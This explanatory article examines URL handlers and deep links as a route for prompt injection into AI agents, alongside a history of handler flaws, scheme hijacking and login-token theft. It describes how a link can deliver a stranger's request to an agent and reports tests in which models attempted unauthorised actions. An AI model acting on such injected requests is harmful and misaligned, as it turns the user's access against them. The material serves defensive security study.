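# Operating system URL handlers and deep links as entry points into AI agents

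## How a link opens an app, and what changes when the app is an agent

A URL handler is an app, or part of an app, that an operating system starts when someone opens a link with a particular prefix. Clicking an email address on a web page opens the mail program with a new message, and clicking an invitation opens a conferencing app at the right meeting. The link can come from a web page, an email, a chat message or another program, so the app can receive instructions from strangers. This has made URL handlers a recurring source of security flaws since at least 2007. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed related flaws in AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, files or accounts. A link that opens an agent may contain a request in ordinary English.

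A URL is the address inside a link, and its scheme is the part before the first colon. Web addresses begin with "http" or "https", email links with "mailto", and phone links with "tel". An app can also register a custom URL scheme, which asks the operating system to send it links that begin with that scheme. A deep link is a link that opens a particular place or action inside an app.

Deep links let people bookmark and share places inside phone apps, and let search engines point to them. *Automating Release of Deep Link APIs for Android Applications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who finds a restaurant in a food app and, without deep links, has to start the app and search again to return to the page. Among the top 200 apps in Wandoujia, a Chinese app store, 35% supported deep links in their first version and 87% in their latest, but 73% of the store's top 20,000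 apps still had none.

### Registering a scheme

Each platform has its own way for an app to claim a scheme, and its own way of delivering the link.

| Platform | Where the app declares its scheme | What the app receives |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, traditional desktop programs | A registry key with the scheme's name, containing a command to run | The whole URL, on the program's command line |
| Windows, packaged apps | The package manifest, a file that describes the app to Windows | An activation event that contains the URL |
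| macOS and iOS | A list of URL types in the app's settings file | A call to one of the app's own functions, with the URL |
| Linux desktops | A desktop entry, a small text file with the scheme and a command | The URL, as one argument of the command |
| Android | An "intent filter" in the app's manifest | An intent, a system message that holds the URL and the requested action |

A program also reads its own options from the command line, so links passed there need careful handling. Microsoft's *Registering an Application to a URI Scheme* warns that certain characters in a link can split it into several arguments, which makes argument injection possible, where a program reads data from a link as an option or command. The Linux desktop specification, in *Exec key*, requires the launcher to pass the URL as a single argument.

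Android makes the app's developer opt in to links from the web. According to Android Developers' *Create deep links*, a browser can open an app through an intent filter only if the filter includes a category named BROWSABLE. On Windows a developer should assume the opposite: Microsoft's *Handle URI activation* says that any app or website can invoke a registered scheme with whatever content it likes. (Microsoft writes URI, a slightly broader term than URL.)

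### A meeting link in five stages

Suppose a conferencing service's web page has a link to a video meeting. The page is the caller, and its link consists of the conferencing app's scheme, a word for joining and a meeting number. When the user clicks, the browser does not handle the scheme itself, so it usually asks permission to open another app, as Microsoft's *Getting started with Protocol Handlers for your web app* describes for Edge, and then hands the link to the operating system. The operating system looks up which app has registered the scheme, starts that app if necessary and delivers the link. The receiver's parser, the code that splits the link into its parts, finds the word for joining and checks that the meeting number has the right form. The app then carries out the action by showing the meeting's waiting room with the camera off.

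Opening an app from a link involves five stages: caller, sending app, operating system, parser and action. Information about the link's origin is lost along the way. The browser has the address of the page and can detect whether the user clicked, tapped or pressed a key (a user gesture). If the link was in an email, the mail program has the sender's address. The operating system deals with the browser or mail program and doesn't need the page's or sender's address. In most cases, the receiver gets only the link.

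Microsoft tells Windows developers that "no caller identity is available" when a link opens their app. iOS has a field for the sending app's identifier, but the system fills it in only when both apps come from the same development team, according to Apple's *sourceApplication* page. Links from Safari and Notes therefore arrive with the field empty, as noted in *MASTG-DEMO-0135*, a demonstration from the software-security foundation OWASP.

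Chromium's *Android IPC Security Considerations* says it is fundamentally impossible for an Android app to determine who sent an intent, unless the sender started the app to get a result back. Android 15 added another way to identify the sender, but according to Android Developers' *ComponentCaller*, the sender must choose to share its identity unless the receiver is a system package or runs under the same user ID. Android also provides a referrer field, but Microsoft's *Activity.Referrer Property* says apps can spoof it.

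Better identification of the calling app would not show who wrote a link. For a link on a web page, the calling app is the browser, regardless of whose page it is. Verified links have the same limit. These are ordinary web addresses that open an app only after the platform has checked that the site and the app each list the other. This check confirms where the link leads, but not who wrote it.

The receiving app has to judge a link by its content, and the platforms' advice reflects this. Microsoft recommends comparing each link with a list of known patterns and never deleting files, changing account data or sending messages based on a link alone. Apple's *Defining a custom URL scheme for your app* tells developers to discard malformed URLs and allow only actions that do not put the user's data at risk. Microsoft's older page adds that the app should ask the user before doing anything dangerous.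 A conferencing app can follow this advice fairly easily because a meeting number has a known form, the link can trigger only a handful of actions, and opening the wrong waiting room causes some embarrassment at worst.

### The same path with an agent at the end

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In an agent, some of that text is requests to use a tool, such as fetching a web page, reading a file, or sending an email. The software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until the task is finished.

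Tools may come with the agent or be added from outside. One common way to add them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. An MCP server is a program or remote service that gives an agent tools. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), also lets servers supply data and ready-made prompts.

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its user did not write or approve. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, so developers can rule out SQL injection, the corresponding attack on databases. A model receives both as one stream of text, and nothing in its workings marks a sentence as an instruction or as data. Developers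 can train a model to favour actual instructions over text in the data that resembles them, or label the data so the model can identify it. David C expects such measures to lower the risk without removing it.

Suppose a news site puts a "summarise this page" button beside an article. The site is the caller, and its link contains the agent's scheme, the article's address and a one-sentence request. The browser and the operating system treat this link just as they did the meeting link, because their work doesn't depend on what kind of app will open. (Some assistants use an ordinary web address instead. The assistant's website is then the receiver, and the operating system may have nothing to route.) The parser extracts the request and either pre-fills the input box, leaving the user to send the text, or auto-submits it, sending the text to the model at once. The model then decides on the action.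 Normally it would call a tool to fetch the article and then write the summary.

Text from strangers enters here through both the article and the request in the link. The article may contain instructions, which is the usual setting for *indirect* prompt injection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this as a setting in which "the adversary never interacts with the model directly". The request in the link was also written by a stranger, but it arrives where the user's own words normally go. Training a model to rank its user's instructions above other text is therefore little help against this request unless the app marks it as having come from a link.

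### What the older checks were relying on

The meeting number had a fixed format, so a parser could reject anything that was not a number of the right length, and a developer could test that rule. A request to summarise an article has no such format. The app can limit its length and strip out odd characters, but a harmful request can be short and use only ordinary characters. A list of forbidden phrases does not solve this either because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

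The request becomes more structured when the model turns it into a tool call with named fields, which might seem a good place to check it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools a model can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its specific values, is authorised before carrying it out. A correctly formatted payment to the wrong account could therefore go through. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the finding applies to the toolkits' defaults and not to every agent built with them.

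Apple's advice to limit the available actions depends on the developer having a list of them. The conferencing app's developer wrote that list and can remove items from it, but an agent's developer may not have one. The model chooses its own sequence of steps from whatever tools it has, and the user may have added an MCP server that the developer has never heard of. The number of actions a link can trigger can therefore grow without any change to the link's format.

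An agent is useful because its user has already connected it to a mailbox, a folder of documents or a company account, so a link can reach them without a password. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the agent as a deputy that uses the user's privileges, so a small change in its instructions can greatly change what happens. Older apps had access too (a conferencing app can use the microphone). The danger depends on how much a given agent can reach when the link arrives, and an assistant with no tools or accounts is not much more dangerous than a search box.

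### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to overwrite the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to write there, destroying the billing information.

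Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which one to use. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users had legitimate reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had the right to write to that file themselves.

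A URL handler is in much the same position as that compiler. A web page normally cannot start programs on a visitor's computer or read the visitor's files, but an installed app can, and a link lets the page supply the app's input. In the older flaws, the app misreads that input or does too much with it.

When the app is an agent, there may be no misreading in the ordinary sense. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that the classic confused deputy is unclear about whom it serves, while an agent serves one user throughout but cannot reliably tell what that user intended. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem as an agent using its authorisation in a way nobody intended.

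The term also has a narrower sense. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it only for agents that exceed their own user's permissions, for instance by showing the salary database to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The wider sense fits links because an agent that acts on a hostile link usually stays within its user's permissions, so checking those permissions wouldn't block the action.

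David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should plan for the residual risk. Mellafe Zuvic reports sandboxed tests in which the injected instructions fitted the task at hand. On average, 15 flagship models attempted an unauthorised action in 19% of trials, and 12 cheaper models did so in 60%. Results for individual models ranged from no attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to an attempt in every trial by GPT-4o mini. These were attempts, not completed attacks, and the instructions came from content the model was reading, not from a link. A score of zero on these tests also doesn't guarantee that a model will always resist.

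David C describes a rule for agents that is close to Hardy's remedy and came out of an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A model reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. The rule is hard to apply to links because of the gap at the fourth stage, where the receiving app seldom learns who a link came from. An app that followed the rule would have to treat nearly every link as a stranger's, including the ones its own user made.

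## How platforms choose the receiving app and ask the user

A receiving app seldom learns who sent a link, so some of the protection has to come before the link reaches the app. The platform chooses which app gets the link, and the browser may ask the user before passing it on. These checks responded to two older worries, that an impostor app would collect another app's links and that a web page would start programs nobody had asked for.

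### Why nobody owns a custom scheme

An app can claim any custom scheme that the platform hasn't reserved by naming it in the app's settings. No registrar limits a scheme to one party at a time, as registrars do for domain names. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps a public list of schemes, but phones and computers don't enforce it.

Two apps can therefore claim the same scheme. *Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined about 165,000 popular apps and found 697 schemes whose links more than one app could open. Many of these collisions were harmless, such as the 238 apps that had registered "geo", a scheme for map coordinates that any map app may handle. Others came from code libraries that many developers had copied. That left 149 schemes that should have belonged to a single app. Some of those collisions were accidental,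 as when Citi Bank's app and six others all chose the scheme "deeplink". Others looked deliberate. QatarTaxi, a taxi app, had registered the scheme of its larger rival Careem and opened its own home screen when it received one of Careem's links.

When several apps claim the same URL scheme, platforms resolve the conflict differently. Apple reserves some schemes for its own apps. For others, it describes the outcome as "undefined" and provides no setting to change it. Android lets the user pick from a list of the competing apps. A traditional Windows program claims a scheme through a registry key, which a later installer can overwrite.

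Hijacking a scheme matters most where the system otherwise prevents apps from accessing each other's data, as on phones. A malicious desktop program running with its user's full rights usually has easier ways to do harm.

### Stolen logins on Apple systems

The most valuable data in a hijacked link is often a login token. When someone presses a "sign in with Google" button in an app, the app may open a browser for the login. Google's site then redirects the browser to a link that uses the app's scheme and contains a secret token proving that the user has signed in. If another app has taken over the scheme, it receives the token.

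*Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) showed that a malicious app could intercept login tokens by registering the same URL scheme as a well-known app. At the time, the Mac usually gave a disputed scheme to the first app that registered it, and iOS gave it to the last. On the Mac, the researchers' app took the Google token meant for Wunderlist, a to-do list app. On the iPhone, it took Pinterest's Facebook token. In both cases it then passed the token on to the real app, so the login succeeded and the user had no reason to be suspicious. Apple had approved the attack apps for its stores, and the researchers withdrew them immediately.

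To measure how common the weakness was, they wrote a scanner that looked for apps sending links without checking which app would receive them.

| | iOS | Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 200 | 1,612 |
| Apps that used the scheme mechanism | 138 | 982 |
| Apps scanned for missing checks | 138 | 200, chosen at random |
| Apps flagged | 106 | 132 |
| Flagged apps tested by hand | 20, all exploitable | 20, all exploitable |

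The scanner measured exposure and found no attacks in progress. Developers were more to blame on macOS than on iOS, because only macOS had a function for finding out which app would open a link. Apple and the other companies acknowledged the reports.

Xing and colleagues thought Android was safe from this attack because it asked the user to choose the receiving app. Liu and colleagues found gaps in that protection. Android asked only when both apps were installed, so a malicious app on a phone without the real one received the links silently. A user could also make the malicious app the default, after which Android stopped asking.

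Apple introduced Universal Links, its alternative to custom schemes, with iOS 9 in 2015. In its 2019 conference talk *What's New in Universal Links*, Apple called custom schemes "inherently insecure" and strongly discouraged new ones. They are still common. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) shows that mobile advertisements on Android use them to open app stores, Baidu's search app and small programs that run without installation.

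### Links that a website vouches for

A verified link avoids the ownership problem by borrowing the ownership of a domain name. On Apple systems it works as follows, according to Apple's *Supporting associated domains*:

1. The developer adds an entitlement to the app, a declaration that lists the domains the app wants to represent.
2. The site's owner publishes a file at a fixed place on the domain. The file lists the permitted apps by identifier, and can say which addresses on the site they may open. The site must serve it over a secure connection, without redirects.
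3. When someone installs the app, the device fetches the file and compares it with the entitlement. Since iOS 14 and macOS 11, it gets the file from Apple's own network of servers. Devices check for a new version about once a week.
4. When the user taps a matching link, the system opens the app and gives it the full address. If the app isn't installed, the page opens in the browser.

According to Apple's *TN3155*, a Universal Link typed into the browser never opens its app, and a link to the domain the user is already browsing stays in the browser. Other companies' browsers may not support Universal Links. Users can long-press a link to choose between the app and the browser, and the device saves that choice for the domain. On the Mac, according to the Apple talk, the link first opens in the browser. Safari then offers the app, and if the user accepts, later links open directly in it.

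Android's version, App Links, dates from Android 6 in 2015. Google's *About App Links* describes a similar exchange. The developer lists the web addresses in the app's manifest and turns on a verification setting. When the app is installed, Android fetches a file from each site and checks that the file names the app and contains the fingerprint of the developer's signing certificate. An impostor app that copies the name fails this check because its maker can't sign it with that certificate. If the check succeeds, matching links open the app without a dialog.

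A newer feature, Dynamic App Links, lets a site change its rules without an app update. It works on Android 15 and later, and Android Developers Blog (2025) announced it that October. According to Google's *Configure website associations and dynamic rules*, the site's file can include or exclude addresses by path or query parameters, and devices periodically refetch the file. The rules can narrow the set of addresses the app's manifest claims but can't extend it.

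### How many developers set it up correctly

Verification requires two parties to each publish the right file, and in the early years most Android developers did not complete it. Of the apps that Liu and colleagues had collected in 2016, 8,878 registered web links. In January 2017, only 415 of these had verification turned on, and 194 passed, or 2.2% of the 8,878. Another 434 apps had the file on their sites, but their developers seem to have forgotten to turn on verification in the app.

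Among the apps that tried verification and failed, the most common problem was a missing file on the website, in 177 cases. In another 60, the file existed but did not list the app or the link. Fewer apps failed because of errors in the app itself, a file served over an insecure connection or a file that Android couldn't read. Amazon's music app failed because the file on Amazon's site did not list it. Four months later, most of the errors were still there, and 192 apps passed. The researchers didn't separate honest mistakes from attempts to claim someone else's domain, which verification is supposed to reject.

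Errors were less common on iOS, where 1,925 (15%) of the 12,570 domains with an association file had one of the errors that the researchers could test for. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that iOS developers would notice a mistake because an unverified link did not open the app. On Android, the link still worked after the user chose the app from a dialog.

If a user told Android in that dialog always to open a certain link in a certain app, the permission also covered every other unverified web link the app had registered. A recipe app that had registered a bank's links could ask for permission to open recipes and, without the user knowing, gain permission to open the bank's links too. The researchers confirmed this flaw on Android 7.1.1 and reported it to Google in February 2017, but they were still waiting for a full response in June.

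"Measuring the Insecurity of Mobile Deep Links of Android" claims that App Links had made hijacking worse. It counted 1,593 apps in suspicious collisions over web addresses, against 893 over custom schemes, but the comparison needs some care because both figures include victims as well as suspected hijackers. Collisions were also easy to create, because registering a popular web address affected existing links across the web. For example, 480 apps claimed google.com. Some of the apps did more than register addresses. One that redirected users' links for convenience wrote every incoming address to a log file, including any private data it contained.

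Google has since changed the rule that allowed this. From Android 12, according to Google's *Behavior changes*, a web link opens an app only if the app is approved for that specific domain, and otherwise opens in the browser. Google's *Verify App Links* explains that an app gets approval through verification or from the user, who can add domains to it in the system settings. The 2.2% figure therefore comes from a system in which failing verification had little consequence, and the pass rate today is probably much higher.

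### Protecting a login when the link may go astray

OAuth is the protocol behind most "sign in with" buttons. In 2017 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued RFC 8252, *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps*, by William Denniss and John Bradley. Under RFC 8252, apps should run the login in the user's browser and prefer a verified link for returning to the app, because the operating system then guarantees which app receives the link. Since login systems also had to work with apps that had not adopted verified links, apps may still use a custom scheme or a small web server that listens only on the user's own machine.

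For all of these routes RFC 8252 requires PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), a method that the same organisation had published in 2015. PKCE assumes that a thief may see the returning link, and makes the theft useless:

1. The app invents a long random secret, *v*, and keeps it.
2. It starts the login and sends the server *H(v)*, where *H* is normally the hash function SHA-256. Working back from *H(v)* to *v* is not feasible.
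3. After the user signs in, the server sends back a link with a temporary code in place of the token.
4. The app sends the code and *v* directly to the server. The server computes *H(v)*, compares it with the value from the start of the login, and issues the token only if they match.

With PKCE, an app that hijacks the link gets the code but not the secret needed to exchange it for a token. PKCE would not have helped Wunderlist or Pinterest in 2015, because their links contained the token itself, which RFC 8252 advises against. It also doesn't stop an impostor app that starts the login itself. Xing and colleagues also did this, by taking over the scheme that opened the Facebook app and running the whole login inside their own app.

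AI agents benefit directly from this work because they connect to mailboxes and company accounts through the same kind of login, and the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules require PKCE. However, the method only works if the app started the exchange. The app can check that a returning login link matches a request it made moments earlier. When a link brings an agent a new request from a web page, there is no earlier secret to check it against.

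### The browser's question

Before a desktop browser hands a custom-scheme link to the operating system, it normally asks the user. Chrome's dialog shows the name of the app and the address of the site that wants to open it. Firefox shows the site, the scheme and the app. Safari asks whether to allow the page to open the named app. None of these dialogs shows the rest of the link. An older Chrome dialog showed the link and the command that would run, and warned that the request might be an attack if the user had not started it. On Linux, Chrome has long shown the name of the desktop's general link opener instead of the app's name.

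Phones are less consistent, partly because verified links exist to remove the interruption.

| Link | What the user normally sees before the app opens |
|---|---|
| Custom scheme, Safari on iPhone | A question naming the app |
| Custom scheme, Android | A choice of apps if several claim the scheme and none is the default, otherwise often nothing |
| Universal Link, iPhone | Nothing |
| Universal Link, Safari on Mac | The web page, with an offer to open the app, until the user accepts once |
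| Verified App Link, Android | Nothing |

A link in an email or chat message may not pass through a browser. The user then gets whatever warning the mail or chat program provides, if any.

Browsers also check for a user gesture. According to its developer documentation, Chrome on Android doesn't let a page open another app without one. On the desktop, Chrome lets a page bring up the dialog once without a gesture, but the user has to click or type before the page can try again, which prevents a flood of dialogs. Under the HTML Standard, a site can also put ads or other outside content in a sandboxed frame, which can't open other apps unless the site allows it or, in some configurations, the user has just clicked.

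A gesture shows that a person is present and doing something on the page, but not that they wanted to open an app, because a click on a "next" button or a cookie notice also counts. It is much weaker evidence of a person's presence when an agent does the tapping, and researchers have already used forged deep links to mislead agents that operate phones.

Chrome and Firefox both offer a checkbox to skip the confirmation dialog in future. It applies to one scheme on one site, and Chrome offers it only on sites with a secure connection. Chrome's earlier checkbox covered a scheme on every site. Google removed it in 2019 and later brought the option back in its narrower form. A user who ticks the box still approves all future links of that scheme from the site after seeing a single dialog. On a forum or a code-hosting site, that can include links written by anyone with an account.

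Administrators can tighten or loosen these controls on company machines. In Chrome, the policy ExternalProtocolDialogShowAlwaysOpenCheckbox can remove the "always open" checkbox, and URLBlocklist can block a scheme entirely. AutoLaunchProtocolsFromOrigins lets listed sites open listed schemes without asking the user. Listing a scheme in URLAllowlist can have the same effect for any site, so it deserves more caution. Firefox has its own version of AutoLaunchProtocolsFromOrigins, and its Handlers policy sets which app opens a scheme and whether to ask first. A company worried about an agent could block the agent's scheme in its browsers, but links from other programs would still get through.

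### How Zoom avoided the question

Each of these dialogs adds a click, which is a nuisance for a conferencing company when it comes at the start of every meeting. Safari 12, released in 2018, began requiring users to confirm each time a page tried to open Zoom. Zoom responded by installing a small web server on its users' Macs. A meeting page could contact this server, which started Zoom directly, without the custom-scheme link that would have triggered Safari's dialog.

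Any other web page could also contact the server. In July 2019 the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that a page could put a visitor into a call with the camera on, unless the visitor had changed Zoom's video setting. The server remained after a user removed Zoom and could reinstall it without prompting the user. Leitschuh had reported the problem to the company in March.

Zoom at first defended the server as a legitimate remedy for a poor user experience, and said other conferencing companies did the same. It also argued that users would notice the meeting window opening and could leave at once, and said it had no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw. These points bear on how much harm was likely, but they don't explain why a page should be able to start a call just because the user visited it.

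Zoom changed course within a day or so of the disclosure and released an update that removed the server. Apple then sent Macs a silent update that also removed it, which reached people who had deleted Zoom and would never have installed its fix. After that, Safari's prompt came back. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission included the episode in a complaint against Zoom. It alleged that the company had bypassed a browser safeguard without adequate notice, and Zoom settled the case.

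Like a custom scheme, a local server of this kind also has no owner. Four years earlier, Xing and colleagues had taken over the local connection between the password manager 1Password and its browser extension, and collected passwords as the user logged in to websites. An agent that accepts instructions through a local server has both problems unless it checks who is connecting.

### The same checks in front of an agent

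Verified links protect an agent's users from impostor apps. A link to an agent may contain a private question or a login code that no other app should receive, so the agent's developer has good reason to use verified links where the platform supports them.

An attacker who wants to send an agent a harmful request, though, needs the link to open the genuine agent, and a link on the assistant's own domain passes the domain check whatever text it carries. Apple's *Supporting universal links in your app* therefore gives developers the same warning about verified links as about custom schemes. Google likewise lists hijacking and weak data validation as separate ways to attack a deep link.

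On a phone, moving from a custom scheme to a verified link can remove a safeguard, because Safari no longer asks the user before opening the app. The change is usually worthwhile for a conferencing app, but if an agent auto-submits a link's text, a single tap can send a stranger's request to the model. Assistants that run as websites have the same problem on any device, since a browser doesn't ask before opening an ordinary web page.

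A vendor that discovers a flaw in how its app handles certain links could edit its association file so that those links open in the browser instead. The change would not require an app update, though Apple devices may take a week to apply it and older Android versions would ignore the new rule. It would help only if the vendor's website did not have the same flaw.

The browser's confirmation dialog is still useful when the link opens an agent. It stops a page from starting the agent silently, and it may make users suspicious if it appears while they are reading an unrelated article. But it gives them much less information than it does for most apps. A user who sees "Open Zoom?" on a meeting page knows roughly what will happen, because Zoom can do only a few things with a link. For an agent, the dialog looks the same whether the link carries a request to summarise the page or to retrieve the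 contents of the user's mailbox. A user who has just pressed a "summarise" button expects the dialog and will probably accept it.

Browser makers could go back to displaying the link, but a long encoded request would be hard to read, and the browser can't determine which tools the agent will use. The agent is better suited to show the request in readable form and ask the user about the action, though how useful that second dialog is depends on what the agent's developer includes in it.

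## How apps have mishandled links since 2007

Once a link gets past the browser's confirmation prompt, its effect depends on how the developer wrote the receiving app. Since 2007, researchers have repeatedly found the same faults in these apps. Some treat part of a link as a command-line option. Others let any link trigger a powerful function, or load an untrusted web page inside their own window. AI apps have had these faults too, sometimes in code unrelated to the language model.

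Many of the flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. The most serious let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer from elsewhere (remote code execution).

### Firefox and Internet Explorer, 2007

Firefox for Windows registered its own scheme, "firefoxurl". The registry entry contained a command with a slot for the link, enclosed in quotation marks so that Firefox would treat the link as a single argument. Internet Explorer passed links on unchanged, which made argument injection possible. A quotation mark inside a link ended the quoted part early, and Firefox read the rest of the link as options.

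One of those options could run script with the browser's own privileges, which are much greater than a web page's. Firefox normally blocked such script, but according to CERT Coordination Center's *Mozilla Firefox URL protocol handling vulnerability* (2007), the block failed when the user opened the malicious page in Internet Explorer. The page could then run programs as the user. The attack only worked on computers with both browsers, but these were common because Internet Explorer was very hard to remove from Windows.

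Greg MacManus of the security company iDefense was among several researchers who found the flaw. When the company reported it, Microsoft replied that Windows was behaving as documented, according to iDefense's *Multiple Vendor Multiple Product URI Handler Input Validation Vulnerability* (2007). The example URL handler in Microsoft's documentation had the same weakness, so developers who followed it had probably built other vulnerable apps. Microsoft later replaced the example and added a security warning.

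Mozilla, which makes Firefox, blamed the sending browser. It argued in *Security Issue in URL Protocol Handling on Windows* that any Windows program that passes on links without escaping quotation marks can send dangerous data to another app. (Escaping or encoding a character means writing it in a form that the receiver won't mistake for punctuation.) Apple had already fixed a similar interaction between Safari and Firefox. Mozilla patched Firefox anyway, but noted in the patch's advisory that Internet Explorer could still pass bad data to other programs (Mozilla, 2007).

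Microsoft put the responsibility on the app receiving the link. Writing for the Internet Explorer team in *Enriching the Web Safely*, Diorinos argued that a browser could not work out which parameters were dangerous for each app because the variety of apps was limitless. CIRCL's catalogue entry for the flaw, *CVE-2007-3670* (2007), mentions the debate and leans towards Mozilla's view that Internet Explorer had failed to mark where the link ended.

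Two weeks after blaming Internet Explorer, Mozilla learned that Firefox also passed links to other programs without encoding them. Mozilla's security chief, Snyder (2007), wrote in *Related Security Issue in URL Protocol Handling on Windows*, "We thought this was just a problem with IE," and added that Mozilla should have caught it while fixing the first flaw. The next version of Firefox encoded spaces and quotation marks before passing links on. In the advisory for this fix, Mozilla (2007) estimated that the vast majority of programs had no dangerous options, though many could still be made to do something unexpected.

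| Date in 2007 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | iDefense reports the flaw to Microsoft and Mozilla |
| 14 June | Microsoft replies that the behaviour is documented |
| 10 July | The flaw becomes public, and Mozilla promises a fix |
| 17 July | Mozilla releases Firefox 2.0.0.5, which rejects the bad data, and Microsoft changes its guidance at about the same time |
| 23 July | Mozilla acknowledges that Firefox has the same fault as a sender |
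| 30 July | Mozilla releases Firefox 2.0.0.6, which encodes outgoing links |

Both companies were partly right. A browser can pass on a link intact without knowing anything about the receiving app, and the internet standard for URLs already required the encoding that would have kept links intact. But an intact link can still trigger a harmful action, and only the receiving app's developer knows which actions are harmful.

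Microsoft could also have changed Windows itself, but according to its *Additional Details and Background on Security Advisory 943521* (2007), this might have broken apps that relied on the existing behaviour. In November, Microsoft (2007) did release a security update for a related flaw in Windows' own code, which caused Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 to mishandle malformed links if Internet Explorer 7 was installed.

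### Electron and the messaging apps, 2018

Electron is a framework for building desktop apps with web technology. Every Electron app contains a copy of Chromium, the browser Chrome is based on. Chromium has many command-line options, some of which can start other programs. A developer who used Electron to write a chat app might never have heard of these options, but the app still accepted them.

In January 2018 Electron's maintainers disclosed that links could inject command-line options into Windows apps that had registered a custom scheme. The flaw, CVE-2018-1000006, allowed remote code execution but did not affect apps on macOS or Linux. Electron's *Protocol Handler Vulnerability Fix* urged developers to update to a fixed version (1.8.2-beta.5, 1.7.12 or 1.6.17).

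Microsoft's Skype and Teams apps were both affected. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Skype URL Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018) and *Microsoft Teams URL Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018) both report that a user who visited a malicious page or opened a malicious file could end up running the attacker's code. Microsoft updated both apps. It had received the Teams report on 12 January, ten days before Electron's first patch.

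That first patch relied on a list of forbidden options. The list did not account for differences in capitalisation, according to Acunetix's *CVE-2018-1000118 Vulnerability in maven package org.webjars.npm:electron*, and Electron corrected this in a later beta. In May, Doyensec's *Electron Windows Protocol Handler MITM/RCE (bypass for CVE-2018-1000006 fix)* (2018) described another way around the fix. Google's Nicolas Ruff had reported this bypass a few days earlier, and Electron was already working on a patch.

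Electron had also suggested that developers who couldn't upgrade add a standard marker to the app's registered command. The marker means "no more options after this point", so Chromium would treat anything in the link as plain data. Apps with this marker were not vulnerable to the May bypass either, because the marker worked without anyone having to anticipate every dangerous option and every way to write it, as the forbidden list required.

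### A handler that came with Windows, 2021

The security company Positive Security set out to find a code execution flaw in a URL handler included with Windows 10, and found one within two weeks. Its *Windows 10 RCE* (2021) describes the flaw, which was in the handler for "ms-officecmd", a scheme that Microsoft's Office app used to start other programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. A link contained structured data that named the program to start and the file to open. The handler passed the file name to that program on its command line, so a specially written file name could add command-line options.

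Teams was the most useful target because it was an Electron app. Electron's 2018 fix was meant to discard the extra options, but the researchers found a gap in it that let a link start any program if Teams was installed but not running. Internet Explorer and the old version of Edge opened such links without asking, so visiting a page was enough. Other browsers asked whether to open LocalBridge, the handler's internal name, which most users would not have recognized.

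Positive Security reported the flaw on 10 March 2021. Microsoft closed the report a day later, saying the attack relied on social engineering, or tricking the user. After an appeal, the company reopened the case, rated the flaw critical and paid $5,000. The researchers thought they qualified for up to $50,000.

The first fix was incomplete, as Kolsek (2021) explains in *Micropatching "ms-officecmd" Remote Code Execution (CVE-2021-43905)*. The handler now checked that a local file existed before starting the program, and it put quotation marks around the file name. But the file could also be a web address, which the check didn't cover, and a quotation mark inside the address could still end the quoted part early. The same mistake had exposed Firefox fourteen years earlier. The researchers could no longer use it to run code through Teams, but they could still inject options into other Office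 programs. Kolsek's company released its own patch, which refused any file name that contained a quotation mark.

Some computers may not have received Microsoft's fix. The company delivered it through the Windows Store, which many businesses block, and at first assigned no CVE number because the fix had not gone through Windows Update. The corrected file had no version number, so administrators couldn't easily tell whether a computer had the fix.

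Positive Security had advised Microsoft to remove the handler if possible, because it accepted complicated input and could start many programs that interpreted file names differently. By early January 2022, the latest version no longer recognised the scheme, and Microsoft had assigned the flaw a CVE number after all.

### Powerful functions open to any link

An app can handle a link as its developer intended and still do harm if the link can trigger an action that a stranger should not control. Watchfire (2007), a security company, warned that a web page could make a visitor's computer start a Skype call. An attacker could receive the call and listen through the visitor's microphone, or run up charges by making the computer call other numbers. Links that used Skype's scheme for plugins could also delete certain files, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Skype URI Processing Arbitrary XML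 File Deletion Vulnerability* (2010). The public advisory came eight months after the flaw was reported to Skype.

In November 2010, the security researcher Nitesh Dhanjani found that if an iPhone user had installed Skype, a web page could open the app and start a call without the user's confirmation. In SANS's *Insecure Handling of URL Schemes in Apple's iOS*, Dhanjani contrasted this with ordinary phone links and approved of the way the iPhone asked the user before dialling them. Ullrich (2010), in *Insecure Handling of URL Schemes in iOS*, noted that the outcome depended entirely on the app that received the link.

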